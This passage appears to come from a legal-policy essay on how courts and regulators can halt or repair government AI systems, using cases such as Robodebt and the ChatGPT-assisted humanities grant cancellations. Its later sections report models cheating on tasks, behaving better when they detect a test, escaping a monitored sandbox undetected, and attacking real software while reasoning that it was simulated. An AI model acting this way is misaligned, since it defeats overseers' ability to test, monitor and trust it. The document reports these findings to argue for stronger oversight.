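A court that removes a system must also consider who will make the next decisions. When Arkansas could no longer use its care formula in 2018, new applicants had to wait because the state had no fallback. Michigan managed better because it switched off only one function. The rest of its computer system kept running, and trained staff reviewed every potential fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). This was possible partly because staff could already handle every stage of a fraud case except generating the questionnaire.

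But adding staff does not help much if they follow the same rules as the software, so a fallback also needs new instructions. Before the shutdown, Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the program's rules, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. This may be one reason the state later reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator. The consultant had also suggested requiring a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed with the software, which would have made it easier to agree.

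Reviewing past decisions also requires enough staff. If each of Michigan's 62,784 reviews took an hour and a half, the time British officials estimated for correcting a Universal Credit award by hand, they would occupy about 52 people for a year. An agency that has automated for years may not have that many people. In a chapter of *Automated States*, by Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), Terry Carney writes that Australia's benefits agency drastically cut its staff and lost much of its experience as it digitised. Its older software had protected people from some of the worst mistakes this could have caused. Switching off such software without rehiring could therefore make decisions worse.

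Before ordering a shutdown, a judge could ask the agency how many cases it handles each week, how many its staff can decide without the software, and how long it would take to train more staff. If there are too few staff to decide every case, the court can leave existing payments in place and have staff decide new applications first. Idaho's court took the first step when it restored people's old care budgets, which required no new assessments.

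## Would this work for more capable AI?

Most systems that judges have dealt with applied fixed rules, so the same file always produced the same result. Public bodies now also use general-purpose language models, which can write an answer to almost any question, and AI agents, which use these models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law article about governing with AI.

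A US court has already undone a mass decision that relied partly on a language model. The judge did not need to understand the model, because the officials who used it had no authority to make the decision. A court would find it much harder to stop a faulty model that an agency is entitled to use.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

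The agency's staff first rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had not linked to these subjects. He gave it a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no answer with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or provide the grant applications.

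ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, a book about American women in Paris, and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to produce the final lists.

The termination letters went out in the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was appropriate for the job. He had asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but Fox and his colleague refused.

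Organisations of scholars and writers, along with several grant holders, sued in May 2025. Judge McMahon issued an interim order that year, before she knew that ChatGPT was involved. The government then gave her 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. In December she ruled that this record was incomplete. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed that ChatGPT had been used.

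McMahon gave final judgment on 7 May 2026, just over a year after the first claim. She ruled that the government had discriminated against particular viewpoints, had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and had let DOGE make decisions that Congress had given to someone else. These rulings did not depend on ChatGPT's accuracy. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," she wrote, because the label was enough to get a grant cancelled.

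The order withdrew all the termination letters and barred the government from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. McMahon had certified the grant holders as a class, so the order protected all of them. It did not require immediate payment or restrict the use of ChatGPT. An agency with the proper authority and lawful criteria could still ask a language model similar questions about other grants.

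### Updates during a lawsuit

Arkansas and Idaho used the same formulas for years, so the claimants' evidence still described the system when the judge ruled. The case against SyRI took nearly two years, and a language model may change several times in that period.

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat. Version 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. If an agency switched versions halfway through a lawsuit, it could truthfully tell the judge that the claimants had tested a model it no longer used.

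Caputo proposes that agencies treat a big enough update to a model as a change to the rule it applies. An update would count if it substantially altered approval rates, made different facts decisive or worsened results for a particular group. The agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. This could help claimants who want a US federal judge to cancel an agency's use of a model, since each major update would be a formal decision they could challenge. But someone has to decide in advance how big a change must be to count, and an agency left to choose its own threshold has a reason to set it high.

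### Shared models and vendors

Dozens of agencies may use the same model for different purposes. If it has a serious flaw, they may all make related mistakes at once. A court order against one agency usually leaves the others free to continue, so claimants may need to sue one agency at a time. A ban on the model would also stop harmless uses such as summarising meetings, so courts will usually need to ban a particular use instead.

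The vendor also controls evidence that the court may need. Houston's school district could not explain its teacher scores because SAS kept the method secret. An agency that rents a language model over the internet does not hold a copy, so if the vendor retires the version that made the disputed decisions, nobody outside the company can test it.

Caputo recommends that agencies negotiate rights to audit the model and to switch to another vendor. If the vendor claims trade secrecy, the judge could let the claimants' experts examine the material confidentially. Caputo would not let an agency use a system to decide people's rights if the vendor lets nobody evaluate it. Judge Smith reached a similar conclusion in Houston.

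Renting an AI system makes a shutdown easier in one way. The vendor can close the agency's account, and confirming that is easier than confirming that staff have stopped using a formula on their own computers. But employees may still have personal accounts with the same vendor or a rival.

### Errors that vary between runs

Robodebt's averaging would have produced the same false debt every time someone repeated it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application might succeed on one run and fail on the next.

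This makes testing harder. If a model makes a particular mistake in a share *e* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Under Stewart's proposal, a person could test a system up to 50 times. Fifty tests would give a 64% chance of catching a mistake that occurs in 2% of runs, and a 95% chance would take 149 tests. A job applicant who changed her graduation year and got a better score would also have to repeat both versions, because the score might have changed anyway.

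Repeated runs can show how often the model makes a mistake, but not what it did in a particular person's case. The claimant needs the original output to show that. Fox's spreadsheets were good evidence because they recorded ChatGPT's answer for each grant.

Variation between runs can also help a claimant. If the same file leads to an award on seven runs and a refusal on three, a judge needs little technical knowledge to find the process arbitrary. Idaho's claimants needed an extensive investigation of the state's data to argue that a formula was arbitrary.

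### Decisions made before anyone complains

On 3 April 2025, Fox told McDonald that termination notices for 1,208 grants to organisations had gone out by email that night. Robodebt, by comparison, wrongly claimed debts from about 270 people a day. No claimant could have reached a judge in time to stop Fox's notices, and the first lawsuit came four weeks later.

ChatGPT only partly explains this speed. Fox had already searched the grants for words such as "equality" and "immigrants", and he could have cancelled hundreds on that basis. The larger reason was that two people could bypass the agency's normal review.

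The court could still help because the government had not spent the money elsewhere, and the interim order stopped it from doing so. An AI agent might do things that are harder to reverse, such as deleting records or paying the wrong people. A compulsory delay before the agent's serious decisions take effect would give people time to object.

### Why a court-ordered test may mislead

A judge who doubts a model may order the agency to test it, but some models behave differently when their instructions look like a test. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 in one added line that its task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older version's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. If a court-ordered test had the same effect as that line, it would reveal only about a fifth of the newer model's cheating.

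The experiment took a couple of days and used one highly artificial task, and its author called it tentative. But Anthropic's own audits suggest the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses the company's tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a choice it made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. Cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

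The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, describes how several properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening. In the paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some of these properties were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

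*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes models that sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous limit of about six minutes. A court therefore cannot assume that a model's written reasoning fully explains how it reached a decision.

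AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitoring software had access to their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The company's safeguards were off for this test, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But it suggests that a judge who lets an agent keep running within limits should ask how the agency would detect a breach.

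A bad result in a test is still strong evidence. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during an AISI exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends taking misconduct in a test seriously even when the model treats the situation as unreal in its reasoning. Courts could do the same and give less weight to a clean result than to a bad one.

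These findings mostly concern agents with a chance to cheat or escape. A model that sorts benefit claims may have no reason to behave differently in a test. The safest check is to examine what it did in real cases. Officials could also take old claims whose correct answers are known and mix them into its normal work without marking them as tests.

Caputo's main proposal is that judges should presume the technical side of a decision to be reasonable if the agency has had its AI properly audited. Claimants could still win by proving a specific flaw. The presumption would encourage agencies to pay for audits, but if the model behaves better during an audit than in daily use, it would also protect agencies whose systems are failing people. Courts should grant the presumption only if the audit includes records from real use.

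### Cancelling everything or repairing part

Caputo warns that cancelling every decision an AI system has made could do more harm than the original flaw. Millions of people might lose decisions that were correct, and the agency might be unable to make new ones for years. Caputo suggests sending the matter back for correction while leaving the existing decisions in force. A judge could also use a targeted injunction to fix one failure, or order outside audits and new purchasing rules if the agency has broader problems. But Caputo accepts that cancellation may be necessary when the AI has systematically refused people who qualified.

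Suppose a model has decided a million benefit claims, approving 700,000 and refusing 300,000. Redoing them all, at an hour and a half each, would keep about 830 people busy for a year. If the court cancelled only the refusals, the work would take about 250 people, and nobody would lose an award.

Full cancellation is safe when it leaves nobody without a decision. In the humanities case, cancelling the terminations put the old grants back in place. Cancelling Robodebt's demands would have worked the same way. But cancelling benefit awards would leave people with nothing until officials decided again.

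The opposite view is that partial repair lets a bad system stay in use, as happened with Arkansas's formula and South Wales Police's cameras after the agencies rewrote some documents. An agency that can satisfy a judge with small corrections has little reason to ask whether it should use the system at all.

But broad halts have also failed, as Kenya's did when people could not get identity cards. The German court's approach to Hesse's police software worked better. The court banned the broadest uses immediately and set a deadline.

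Partial repair is reasonable if the agency can separate the faulty part from the rest and will lose permission to use the system if it misses a deadline. Separating the faulty part is often hard with a language model. Engineers can remove an unfair rule from a formula, but they may not be able to find the cause of an unfair pattern in a model's answers. If they can't, the judge should stop the agency from using the model for that task but let it keep using the model for others.

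### What regulators can stop

A regulator can act without waiting for a claimant. Austria's data protection authority banned the jobseeker scores before their national launch. Data protection authorities across the EU can order an organisation to stop processing personal data. Italy's authority used its powers against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month while it made changes.

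The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives national authorities power over AI systems themselves. If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act and threatens people's safety or basic rights, it can demand that the organisation responsible correct or withdraw the system. If the organisation does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. The Act treats software that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight.

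Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Until they apply, an authority has fewer breaches to base an order on. But the Act's bans, including one on some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and data protection law still covers most systems that make decisions about individuals.

The rules are less settled in the United States. Gaikwad and colleagues record that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. They also cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, which found public records of the government carrying out fewer than 40% of them. The government may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record, but an outsider could not tell.

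Regulators are also easier to pressure than judges. Australia's ombudsman removed a section on Robodebt's legality after the department objected. A regulator with the power to suspend software would probably have stopped Robodebt sooner than the courts did, if it was independent enough to use that power. People would still need a court if the regulator refused to act, and agencies would need one if the regulator went too far.

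### What an effective order would contain

A court should first make sure the evidence is preserved. The Arkansas department had lost the data behind its care tiers, and the government's first set of documents in the humanities case left out ChatGPT. Officials in that case had also used auto-deleting messages, although McMahon found no proof that they meant to hide evidence. An agency that uses a language model should save the model version, instructions, input and output for every decision, and log any updates. If it rents the model, its contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available during a lawsuit.

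The order should also name an official who can switch the system off. McDonald's name was on letters he had not sent, about decisions he did not control. Caputo would have each agency record who owns a system and who may change it. A judge could require the named official to swear, by a fixed date, that the banned use has ended. The official must be able in practice to close accounts and cancel an agent's access to other systems. The order should also cover tasks in progress, since stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments could leave some people paid twice and others not at all.

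Staff need to practice a fallback before anyone depends on it. When courts stopped Arkansas's care formula and Kenya's Maisha Namba, new applicants had to wait. An agency could run its service without the model for a day or two each year and count the cases its staff completed. That count would be better evidence for a judge considering a halt than an official's prediction that it would cause chaos.

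People also need to know that a system affected them and that a court has ruled on it. SyRI's targets usually did not find out, and most people with robodebts did not know that tribunals had rejected the method. McMahon ordered the government to send written notice of her ruling to every affected grant holder. Similar notices should explain how to have a decision reviewed and by what deadline. Michigan's six-month deadline shows how much people can lose if they find out late.

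Any permission to keep using a disputed system should expire automatically. Kenya's High Court set no date for checking the conditions it placed on the Huduma register, and Canada's Supreme Court set no deadline for research into the prison risk scores. For a language model, permission could end after a year or at the next major update, whichever came first. The agency would have to bring new evidence to the court to continue using the model.
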